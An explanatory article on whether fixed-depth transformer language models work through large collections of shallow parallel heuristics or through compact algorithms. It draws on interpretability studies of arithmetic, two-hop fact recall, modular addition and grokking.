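# Parallel heuristics and serial algorithms inside fixed-depth language models

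## What fixed depth means, and how a heuristic differs from an algorithm

A language model is a neural network that takes in a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the same whether the question is trivial or hard. One run from input tokens to a prediction is called a forward pass.

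A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a chain of reasoning it can complete in one forward pass. Researchers disagree about what training produces under that limit. Some think the network learns a very large collection of simple rules that act in parallel and together make the right answer the most likely output. Others think it learns compact step-by-step procedures, closer to what a programmer would write. A third view holds that the architecture matters most, because with so few sequential steps available, a network has to do most of its work in parallel, whatever training would otherwise produce. The answer matters for whether people can understand how these models work internally, and for how much reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down.

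### The parts of a transformer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models calculate, uses the example prompt "226 − 68 =". The prompt has four tokens in Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, because every whole number up to 1,000 has its own token in that model. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and keeps one vector for every position in the text.

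That vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back to it, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Each of its several heads computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold to the current position's stream. In the subtraction prompt, Nikankin and colleagues found a few heads that matter, each copying information from one number or from the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. The copying is necessary because the model predicts the answer from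 that last position alone.

The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the stream with a fixed pattern of weights, its key, and the closer the match, the more it adds of a second fixed vector, its value. A neuron is in effect a graded if-then rule. Leaving out a rescaling step before each part, the equations that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for layer l come to this:

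aₗ = Attentionₗ(hₗ)

mₗ = MLPₗ(hₗ + aₗ)

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here h is the stream, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Because components add their outputs to the stream, many of them can each raise the same token's score a little without using one another's results.

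### Steps in sequence and steps side by side

A layer can use only what lower layers have already added, so a step that needs another step's result has to happen in a higher layer. If each step takes one layer, a forward pass allows at most as many dependent steps as there are layers. But an MLP can also use what attention in the same layer has just added, which would give a 32-layer model 64 steps. GPT-J, an open model that *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) mentions as an exception, runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its limit doesn't double. Some steps surely take several layers, which lowers the practical limit.

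A longer prompt does not allow more serial steps. Commenters on the LessWrong post *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* pointed out that later positions can directly use the internal results of earlier positions. However, each layer can use only results from lower layers. A result computed by layer 20 at the tenth token is available at the eleventh token only from layer 21 upward.

A transformer can do more computation in sequence by writing out intermediate tokens. Each new token joins the input, and the next forward pass processes it from the first layer up. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as the only way a transformer can carry information from its late layers back to its early ones. A 32-layer model that writes 100 intermediate tokens before it answers can run about 3,200 layers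 in sequence. These written steps are called a chain of thought, while reasoning that stays in the activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) is called latent reasoning. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, however, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while the stream holds thousands of numbers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use measures from the theory of computation that don't depend on what counts as a layer. They treat a computation as a set of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Its serial depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Its width is how many operations run at the same step, and its circuit size is the total number of operations. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions in a single chain, so the circuit size and serial depth are both seven. Adding them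 in pairs takes four additions at once, then two, then one, which keeps the circuit size at seven but reduces the serial depth to three.

Counted this way, a single layer has a depth of several dozen, mostly from sums over thousands of terms in just such a tree of pairs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimate the depth of a standard transformer's forward pass as

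depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the stream's vector, S the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, 4,096 numbers and 8,192 tokens, that gives 32 × 78, or 2,496. Doubling the vector to 8,192 numbers raises the depth by about 5 percent, to 2,624. Doubling the layers doubles it. The absolute figures depend on which operations one treats as elementary, so comparisons between models mean more than any single value, but the formula does show why the layer count is a decent stand-in for serial depth.

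Depth has not grown much, either. Sheffield and colleagues find only slow growth across openly released models. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A looped transformer gains depth without adding weights by applying the same layers several times. Its depth is the depth of one pass through the loop times the number of passes, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers.

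### Heuristics, lookup tables and algorithms

A heuristic, in this debate, is a simple local rule that raises or lowers the scores of some answers when the input fits a pattern, and that covers only part of the inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises 31 candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that a second neuron responds to the last digits 6 and 8 by raising every number that ends in 8, and that a third rule, based on remainders after division by three, raises every number that leaves a remainder of two. The first two rules both raise 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 is raised by all three. None of the rules performs the subtraction or needs another rule's output.

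A lookup table stores the answer to each input separately. A table for adding any two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, needs one retrieval per question, and can't answer 1,000 + 5. In principle a table can compute any function at shallow depth, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the input, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. Their definition of depth therefore includes only circuits of reasonable size, since otherwise every computation would count as shallow. Complexity theorists also doubt that modest extra width can replace depth in general.

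An algorithm is one short procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, including inputs of sizes not seen in training. School column subtraction is an example. It uses a small set of digit differences and a rule for borrowing, and it works for numbers with three digits or three hundred.

An algorithm can be highly parallel. Adding numbers in pairs, for example, works for any quantity of numbers, and its depth grows only with the logarithm of that quantity. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves similar results for transformers. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can exactly recognise regular languages (which amounts to tracking a state through a string, such as whether a light is on after a long series of switch flips) and exactly decide whether a path connects two points in a network. A model that works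 in parallel could therefore be using either heuristics or an algorithm. A comment under another LessWrong post, *Maybe a Bag of Heuristics Is All There Is*, quotes a definition of an algorithm as "a finite description of a fast parallel circuit for every size".

There is no sharp line between a heuristic and an algorithm. That post defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data, and one reader objected that any forward pass breaks down into such functions. They then discussed shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A table for all 25 shifts has 650 entries. A rule for "next letter" has only 26, and a procedure that repeats it as often as the shift requires is clearly an algorithm. The post's author described a model that has the next-letter rule but can chain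 it only a few times as a set of heuristics, and conceded that it might fit someone else's definition of an algorithm. It seems best to treat the two words as the ends of a scale. A mechanism is closer to the algorithm end if it needs fewer separate rules and keeps working further outside the range of its training examples.

### Three ways to store the same facts

Answering "Who is the mother of the singer of *Superstition*?" takes two steps, and the unstated answer to the first, Stevie Wonder, is the bridge entity. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) calculate how much information a network must store to answer such questions in different ways. A small example with round numbers shows the logic.

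Suppose there are 1,000 entities and 10 relations (mother, boss, best friend and so on). The one-step facts fill a table of 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 entries. A model could answer two-step questions from a composed table, which lists the final answer for every entity and every pair of relations. This table has 100,000 entries but needs only one lookup per question. The model could instead store two copies of the fact table, one in lower layers for the first step and one in higher layers for the second. A looped model could store one copy and use it for both steps.

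| Questions | Method | Entries to store | Lookups in sequence | Entries in use during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | Composed table | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Two steps | Two copies in different layers | 20,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Two steps | One table in a loop | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Three steps | Composed table | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Three steps | Three copies in different layers | 30,000 | 3 | 30,000 |
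| Three steps | One table in a loop | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 |

The last column is a rough proxy for circuit size, since an ordinary layer multiplies its input by all of its weights on every run, including those for irrelevant entries. The number of entries to store is a proxy for description length, the number of bits needed to write a computation down as a program or as weights. Naming one of 1,000 entities takes about 10 bits, so the single fact table takes about 100,000 bits and the composed two-step table about a million.

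The composed table has the least serial depth but by far the greatest size. The loop and the copies have the same depth and circuit size, and differ only in description length. That difference depends on the language of the description. A computer program can store one table and call it twice, but the weights of a standard transformer have to contain both copies. Much of the dispute is about which of depth, size and description length, if any, training keeps low.

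The counts assume that any relation can follow any other and that the composed table has no regularity to exploit. The first assumption does not hold in the data that Johnston and colleagues made up for their experiments, where 17 relations lead to another person but 4 properties, such as birth city, can come only at the end. For 1,000 people that would mean 357,000 composed entries against 38,000 for the two-layer arrangement, so the composed table is still much larger. The second assumption matters more. Johnston and colleagues made it true by drawing every relation at random, so "child" is not even the inverse of "parent". In real families the mother's husband is usually the father, and a short rule can replace a good part of the table. Real facts probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

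The methods also differ in how they handle new questions. Johnston and colleagues reason that, if training sets only the contents of the tables, a composed table can answer only questions that appeared in training. Two copies can answer a new combination if the first fact has been used as a first step in training and the second fact as a second step. A loop only needs to have learned each fact once, as either step. A standard transformer also needs the first fact to be stored in an earlier layer than the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) estimates that facts spread evenly over the layers would be in the right order only half the time.

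### Tools for looking inside

Telling such mechanisms apart requires examining the trained network. Researchers often look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on some task. The word has a different meaning in "circuit size".

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with an average over many inputs, and checking what the model can still do. When Nikankin and colleagues averaged out everything in Llama3-8B except their candidate arithmetic circuit, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, on a measure based on the correct answer's score. Csordás and colleagues remove whole layers by letting the stream pass them unchanged. Ablation can hide what a component did, because other components can behave differently once it is missing.

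Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another prompt instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on "21 + 17 =" and saves the activations, then runs it on "226 − 68 =" with one component's output replaced by its saved output. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component carries information the answer depends on.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to pick the right answer out of 1,000 possible numbers. The probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onward, which suggests that the answer forms in those layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

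The logit lens requires no training. It applies the final matrix to the stream at each middle layer, as if no more layers followed, to rank the tokens there. The method comes from a 2020 LessWrong post by nostalgebraist. If "Stevie" ranks high halfway up the stack while the model is working on the question about the singer's mother, that suggests a chain of lookups more than a composed table. If "Stevie" does not rank high, the result is harder to interpret, because a middle layer may hold the bridge entity in a form that the final matrix does not decode well. Later versions try to correct for this. The tuned lens, one of several that *MicroLens* (2026) lists, learns a separate translation for each layer.

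## The case that language models are collections of shallow heuristics

Researchers who look inside trained models often find small rules, like the neuron in Llama3-8B that raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180. Some people have concluded that models contain little else. The 2024 post *Maybe a Bag of Heuristics Is All There Is* states this view most directly, in a deliberately strong form that might turn out to be false.

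### The heuristics hypothesis

The post makes one claim about how networks compute and another about the future of AI. The first, "all there is", is that each layer contains many heuristics and later layers use their outputs. The post's definition of a heuristic includes any true-or-false or arithmetic operation, such as adding five to a "dog" feature when "dog ears" and "dog snout" are both present. It also includes lookups, such as going from "location of the Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". A network handles something new by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in its training data.

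"All you need" refers to the prediction that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, would be enough for artificial general intelligence. The author is less sure of this. The argument for it is that if scaling up a model mostly adds heuristics and combinations, and larger models keep getting more capable, then nobody can currently say where heuristics stop being enough. A later addition to the post drops the term "general intelligence" and predicts only that deep networks will run on heuristics for the next ten years, however capable they become.

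This view is compatible with a model planning or searching, but the author expects any planning to consist of heuristics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher quoted in the post, had written about four years earlier that systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) look like a "grab bag of heuristics". He expected the heuristics to become more general as systems improved, but not to separate neatly into a goal, a model of the world and a search procedure.

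### Lookup tables of circuits

The LessWrong post *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* says that in 2019 its author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be almost uncontrollable, pursuing their goals ruthlessly and finding extreme ways to reach them. The models of early 2026 did not seem that way to the author. The post proposes that this is because they are collections of "depth-limited, composeable and error-correcting circuits, computed in superposition".

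A depth-limited circuit has to finish within one forward pass, and composable circuits can use each other's outputs as inputs. Error-correcting circuits tolerate some noise in their inputs. Superposition lets circuits share neurons, so a network can hold more circuits than neurons. The model resembles a lookup table, except that it looks up a stored circuit suited to the input instead of a stored answer.

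If this is right, the picking must also be shallow, because it happens in the same forward pass. The author thinks this shows in how models attack hard problems. They try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to work out a more complicated plan. The author bases this on an impression from watching models work and is unsure about the larger picture, giving a 55 percent probability to "LLMs are agents" and 45 percent to "LLMs are stochastic parrots".

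### Why training would add narrow rules first

Gradient descent, the method that trains these models, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error on each training example, then averages those changes over a batch of examples. One commenter on the lookup-table post contrasted this with evolution, where mutations are random and selection acts on their value over a whole lifetime, so a general learning ability helps an animal every time it is used. Instead of making random changes, gradient descent takes the step that looks best for the current examples, so it passes over changes that would help little on any of them but would be very valuable across many situations. The commenter concluded that gradient descent tends to learn local structure.

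Narrow rules may also be hard to remove. Another LessWrong commenter compared them to the small crystal grains in a metal. Merging the grains into one large crystal would lower the metal's energy, but each atom first has to leave its place, which takes energy, so in many metals the grains never merge. Similarly, a narrow rule contributes to correct answers, so removing it reduces accuracy, even if one general procedure could eventually replace a hundred such rules. The commenter they were replying to thought that many forms of regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages needlessly complicated solutions, help remove these rules.

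The argument from local updates seems weaker than it looks. If a rule helps on one training example in a thousand, only that example reinforces it, whereas every example reinforces a general procedure. Gradient descent should therefore favor narrow rules only when a partly learned general procedure is useless. Partly learned column addition is useful, since getting the last digit right eliminates nine answers in ten. A partial algorithm can be a good heuristic, and training might gradually turn it into the full algorithm.

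### Language as a long list of regularities

Even if gradient descent had no such bias, much of language may simply have no short description. There is no formula for which city contains which monument. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They proposed that what a network knows comes in discrete chunks, or quanta, that the network learns in order of how often the training data uses them, and that this frequency falls off as a power law. If quantum number k has a frequency proportional to 1/kˢ, with s greater than 1, then the error still left after the network has learned the first n quanta is the sum of all the later terms:

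remaining error ∝ Σₖ₍ₖ₎₌ₙ₊₁ 1/kˢ ≈ 1 / ((s − 1) nˢ⁻¹)

"Remaining error" here means the error that more learning could remove. If every quantum takes up about the same number of weights, the number of quanta learned, n, grows in proportion to model size. For example, if s = 1.5, a model four times as large learns four times as many quanta and has half the remaining error.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that a network can learn a quantum only if the training text contains some minimum number of tokens that use it. Under this assumption, the number of learnable quanta grows as the amount of text to the power 1/s. With s = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much text. Repeating the same text doesn't help, because it adds no new rare skills.

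This would explain how a model's average error can fall smoothly while it learns thousands of separate things, each at a different time. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law the theory requires. The heuristics post's author interprets a quantum as either a new heuristic or a new connection between two existing ones.

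The quantization model supports the idea that a network learns a long list of quanta, but it doesn't require a quantum to be shallow. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes quanta as discrete computations that help reduce the error, so a complete procedure for addition would qualify.

Some evidence also suggests that the items depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training. The paper proposes an alternative "domino" model, in which finishing one skill triggers the learning of another. This model fits published results on training better, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that examined language models at different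 points in training and found that component tasks appear before the tasks composed of them, an order that frequency alone would not guarantee.

### How the rules combine, and how many fit

The residual stream may be enough to coordinate a transformer's rules, since every rule reads from it and adds to it, and no component has to decide which rules apply. A commenter on the lookup-table post argued that the shared stream more or less forces circuits to be compatible, and pointed to experiments in which swapping neighbouring layers barely affected performance.

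The author meant a different kind of compatibility, between one forward pass and the next, and suspects that reinforcement learning selects circuits whose output tokens other circuits can use. In the author's experience, one DeepSeek model switched to a different genre of text about every 20 tokens before such training. Another commenter replied that ordinary training should already produce compatible circuits, at least for text similar to the training data.

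A very long list of rules also has to fit into a limited number of neurons. Much factual recall amounts to checking whether two things are present together, such as "Michael" and "Jordan" for basketball or "Michael" and "Phelps" for swimming. The lookup-table post relies on a 2024 mathematical result that, if few features are active at once, a single MLP layer can approximately perform this check for every pair among m features with a number of neurons that grows only about as fast as m to the power 2/3. For 1,000 features, that means about 100 neurons for 499,500 pairs, leaving out logarithmic factors that can be large.

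The number of circuits is still limited. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* derives that √(zTd²/D²) must be small for many small circuits to run inside one large network without creating too much noise for each other. Here T is the number of circuits, d the width of each, D the width of the large network's layers and z the number of circuits active at once. With layers 4,096 wide, circuits 16 wide and 10 active at a time, T must stay well below about 6,500.

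The number of circuits in a network can grow faster than its width, as the lookup-table post says, but only in proportion to the number of weights, which grows with the square of the width. The post's author guesses that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. The proportional limit lowers that ceiling to below a trillion. If each circuit needs a few hundred weights, the ceiling falls to billions, which is still a very large collection of heuristics.

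### An unlimited bag explains everything

The main objection to the heuristics hypothesis, which its author also raises, is that it is compatible with every possible finding, because any computation can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited. The heuristics post gives two examples. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, appears to use a bag of heuristics, but the author grants that one could also say it has learned a model of the board. Leela, a chess network, may look several moves ahead or may only have memorised patterns that span several moves. The author isn't sure which, and thinks a set of heuristics could describe the network in either case.

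The author replies that the claim would be partly wrong if people could not understand the heuristics after separating them out. But this tests whether people can understand an explanation, not whether the model uses a general algorithm, since people can also understand general algorithms such as column subtraction.

A commenter proposed limits that would give the hypothesis real content:

- Each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics below it and influences fewer than five above it.
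- No more than 30 bits pass into or out of a heuristic.
- Understanding a heuristic requires reference to at most four others in its layer.
- The model uses each heuristic in fewer than five different ways.
- The whole model has fewer than 50 layers of heuristics.
- Large groups of parallel heuristics often output the same type of information.

The commenter offered the numbers only as suggestions and thought some combination of such limits would be enough. The commenter warned that without limits, nobody would ever discover the idea's value if it is true or reject it if it is false. The author agreed that limits would make a stronger hypothesis but preferred to wait for more experiments, and accepted that the idea did not yet make many concrete predictions.

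That seems a fair description of the hypothesis as it stood in 2024. However, a strict limit of five inputs would exclude the best-known bag of heuristics, the one Nikankin and colleagues studied in arithmetic, because many neurons there add to the score of the same answer. The limit would have to exempt the final step that sums their contributions. The proposed 30-bit limit would be easier to meet, since two numbers below 1,000 take only about 20 bits.

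The evidence is also likely to be lopsided. The heuristics post points out that simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complex data structures, so they would find more evidence for heuristics whether or not models mostly rely on them.

### Whether stacked heuristics amount to reasoning

Several critics accept much of the description of language models as bags of heuristics or lookup tables, but don't think it follows that the models can't really reason. One commenter on the lookup-table post agreed that models work roughly this way, but argued that if such circuits can produce reasoning, the whole may behave differently in kind from its parts. The commenter saw the human brain as similar, with fairly crude mechanisms producing each thought and the thoughts together accomplishing impressive things. Another pointed out that shallow circuits can be as simple as single logic gates,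 and that enough logic gates can make up any program.

*Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that phrases like "just look-up tables" also imply that models only memorise and cannot handle inputs unlike their training data. It cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to human ones.

The lookup-table post concedes that long chains of thought may link enough circuits together to make the argument moot. The position is therefore strongest as a claim about a single forward pass. A model that writes out shallow steps one after another can carry out a long computation, and we then learn little about the limits of the whole from describing each step.

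### What the position predicts

For arithmetic, the position implies that a model's accuracy on a problem depends on how many of its rules cover that problem. The model should do well on the kinds of numbers common in training and badly on longer ones. Removing a group of neurons should damage the problems that fit their pattern and leave the others mostly intact. Errors should look like the results of close votes among heuristics, but some such errors have other explanations. If a model answers 168 to 226 − 68, the last digit is right and the answer is in the right range, as a vote would suggest, but a pupil who forgets to borrow in column subtraction also gets 168. An answer of 178 would point more clearly to heuristics. The heuristics post concedes that a model would probably learn a general algorithm with unlimited training, but predicts that very powerful systems will arrive well before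 that point.

The heuristics view's predictions about chained facts depend on the version. A composed table would fail on new combinations and would not need the bridge entity. If one lookup can feed another, as the heuristics post allows, the model should succeed on only some new combinations, because the second lookup must be able to read the first one's output. Its success should also fall quickly as chains get longer. Finding a representation of Stevie Wonder in the middle layers during the question about *Superstition* would count against the composed table but not against heuristics in general.

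*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the bluntest prediction about unfamiliar inputs: a model can do tasks that are similar enough to ones in its training data, and no others. On this view, how rare a task is matters separately from how hard it is, and rarity hurts models more than it hurts people. For example, switching from chess to chmess, a version with slightly altered rules, should hurt a model's performance more than a human player's. This test works only if someone decides beforehand what counts as similar, since otherwise any success at chmess could be attributed to its resemblance to chess. The heuristics post predicts that progress will bring fewer sudden jumps in ability, and that models will become very good at some things while staying bad at others.

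## The case that training finds compact algorithms

Other researchers think that gradient descent searches through the computations a network could perform and ends at simple ones built from reusable parts. They call this the program-synthesis hypothesis, after the field in which computers search for a program that meets a specification. Versions of it are common among interpretability researchers and at frontier AI laboratories, though few people have written down the whole argument.

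### Learning as a search for programs

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a theoretical learner that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Nobody can run it, and even approximations take exponential time. The hypothesis, inspired by this learner, is that deep learning does something similar by a different method. Here, a "program" is a computation made of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs.

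A commenter on *Maybe a Bag of Heuristics Is All There Is* proposed almost the same limit for heuristics, so both camps could be describing the same network. They disagree about how large the mechanism is and how much it is reused. If training favors the simplest program that fits the data, the mechanism should stay small as the number of cases grows, whereas a bag of heuristics should get larger.

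Some of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Olah and colleagues traced the weights of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and found that its car detector takes input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Those detectors take input from simpler shape and edge detectors, which the network reuses for many other categories. However, this is only weak evidence against heuristics, because the heuristics post uses nearly the same example (dog ears plus dog snout) to support its own view.

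A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against the idea that training only produces a lookup table. They trained an image classifier on correctly labelled pictures, and it did well on new ones. They then trained the same network, with the same settings, on randomly labelled pictures, and it fitted those almost perfectly too. The network could therefore have memorized the correct labels, but it learned something that also worked on new pictures. A training bias toward simple programs would explain this, but so would a bias toward heuristics that apply to many pictures.

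Advocates concede that the hypothesis is not yet precise. Programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so one can gradually change weights that implement one program into weights that implement another without passing a point where the program clearly changes. Nobody has a definition that settles which program a given set of weights implements, and nobody knows how gradient descent, which uses only local information, could search for programs so efficiently. Gradient descent can't find every short program. The weights of a large network could hold a short program that generates pseudorandom numbers, but if training could recover such programs from their outputs in a reasonable time, it would break modern cryptography.

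They also concede that interpretability researchers rarely get clean results from large networks. They reply that neuroscientists' tools also failed to explain a microprocessor running Atari games, although it plainly runs programs. That is a fair point, but it shows only that a network could be running a program that researchers' tools fail to find. The best evidence that training finds compact algorithms comes from networks small enough to analyze completely.

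### A network that adds by rotating

Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock face. With a modulus of 113, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this addition, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs.

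The trained network places each number on a circle, with the number a at an angle of 360° × ka/113 for frequency k. With k = 14, each increase of one turns the point by about 44.6°, so 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1° after removing whole turns. The two angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after removing a full turn, which is the angle for 17.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, so it can't add the angles directly. Its attention heads and neurons use two identities from school trigonometry:

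cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 50 and 80, these give 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2°. The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score of

cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is lower for every other c. But a single frequency barely separates some answers. At k = 14, moving eight numbers along the line takes the point almost exactly round the circle, so 25 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. If all five count equally, the totals for 50 + 80 look like this:

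| Frequency k | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues ran unusually thorough tests of this explanation by intervening on the network. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from the trigonometric formulas raised the error by only 3 percent. Removing all but the five key frequencies from the output cut the error by 70 percent. Blocking the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines made the network worse than random guessing.

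Researchers now call this the clock algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) mentions later work in which other networks learned a different method, nicknamed "pizza".

### Memorising first, generalising later

The network did not learn the clock algorithm straight away. By about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it had memorised its training questions but still did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this late jump grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

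The network changed more gradually than the jump suggests. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on the training questions. This effect grew steadily between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the error on new questions stayed flat. The clock circuit was therefore forming throughout this period, alongside the memorised answers. Over the next 4,600 epochs the network lost most of what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new questions jumped.

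In this network, training removed thousands of memorised answers even though all of them were correct. This is evidence against the idea that narrow rules stay in place once learned.

### Why the general circuit wins

The pressure to remove them came mostly from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training runs include. With θ for all the weights and α for the strength of the penalty, the network minimises

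total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

A network that already answers every training question correctly can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident. That takes larger logits, which usually take larger weights, but the weight penalty favors smaller weights.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. When two circuits both answer the training questions, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn.

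A memorising circuit must store something for every example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. The answers to Nanda's roughly 3,830 training questions contain about 26,000 bits, and twice as many questions would need twice as many bits. The clock circuit can use the same five frequencies in either case. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit should therefore be more efficient.

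Varma and colleagues confirmed that memorising needs larger weights as the data grows and that the general circuit does not. They also used the theory to predict that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a set below the critical size, which nobody had reported before. When they tried this, the network did return to memorising, and its accuracy on the remaining questions fell to nearly zero. As predicted, the size at which this happened barely depended on the strength of the weight decay. Under the theory, networks could also generalise only partly near the critical size, and at least 6 of 200 runs did, one of them at 83 percent accuracy.

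The account is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) suggests a simpler explanation for its own small network, which is that after a certain point the network can reduce the training error further only by learning the right features. Neither account is a direct claim that training favours short descriptions. The size of the weights is a different measure from the number of bits in a program, and theorems about simplicity need not apply to both.

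### One task and heavy pressure

Nanda's network had one task and went through the same few thousand examples 40,000 times under strong weight decay. It didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. A language model, by contrast, usually sees its training text about once and has to learn spelling, grammar and facts at the same time.

However, repetition may matter less than it seems. The network generalised without delay when its training set included 60 percent or more of the questions. Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition, with new random problems at every step, and it never went through a memorising phase. It learned the six digits of the answer at different times, each with a rapid fall in error. This suggests that a model can build a general procedure from useful parts, and that it might find one sooner if it rarely sees the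 same example twice.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking across ten training snapshots of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights that sends each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks in each layer. The model memorised different groups of text at different times, and its scores on related benchmark questions rose later, with longer delays for harder material. After the model had memorised a group of texts, the paths those texts took through the experts became more similar.

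This fits a move towards shared machinery, but experts can share heuristics as easily as algorithms. Li and colleagues also matched training texts to benchmark questions by similarity, which is weak evidence that learning a text caused success on the matching question. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many kinds of circuits of widely varying efficiency, in which case there would be no single jump to find.

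### An algorithm with little depth

The clock algorithm is itself wide and shallow. It runs in one layer, processes five frequencies in parallel, and scores all 113 candidates at once. Its final step is a vote, similar to the one Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B's arithmetic.

But each of those neurons helps with only a small part of the problems, whereas each frequency in the clock network contributes to every problem. Five frequencies replace thousands of stored answers and also give correct answers to problems that weren't in the training data. That makes the procedure an algorithm, and it works for any modulus, but the trained weights work only for 113, and the network has no token for 114. Modular addition is therefore good evidence that training can find compact solutions, but almost no evidence that it finds long serial ones.

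### Room to memorise

Models with enough space to memorise can still learn general rules. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division. The models could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorising half of all the questions for a modulus of 113 takes about 55,000 weights. Models with more than enough capacity often generalised immediately, and only those above a further threshold consistently memorised first.

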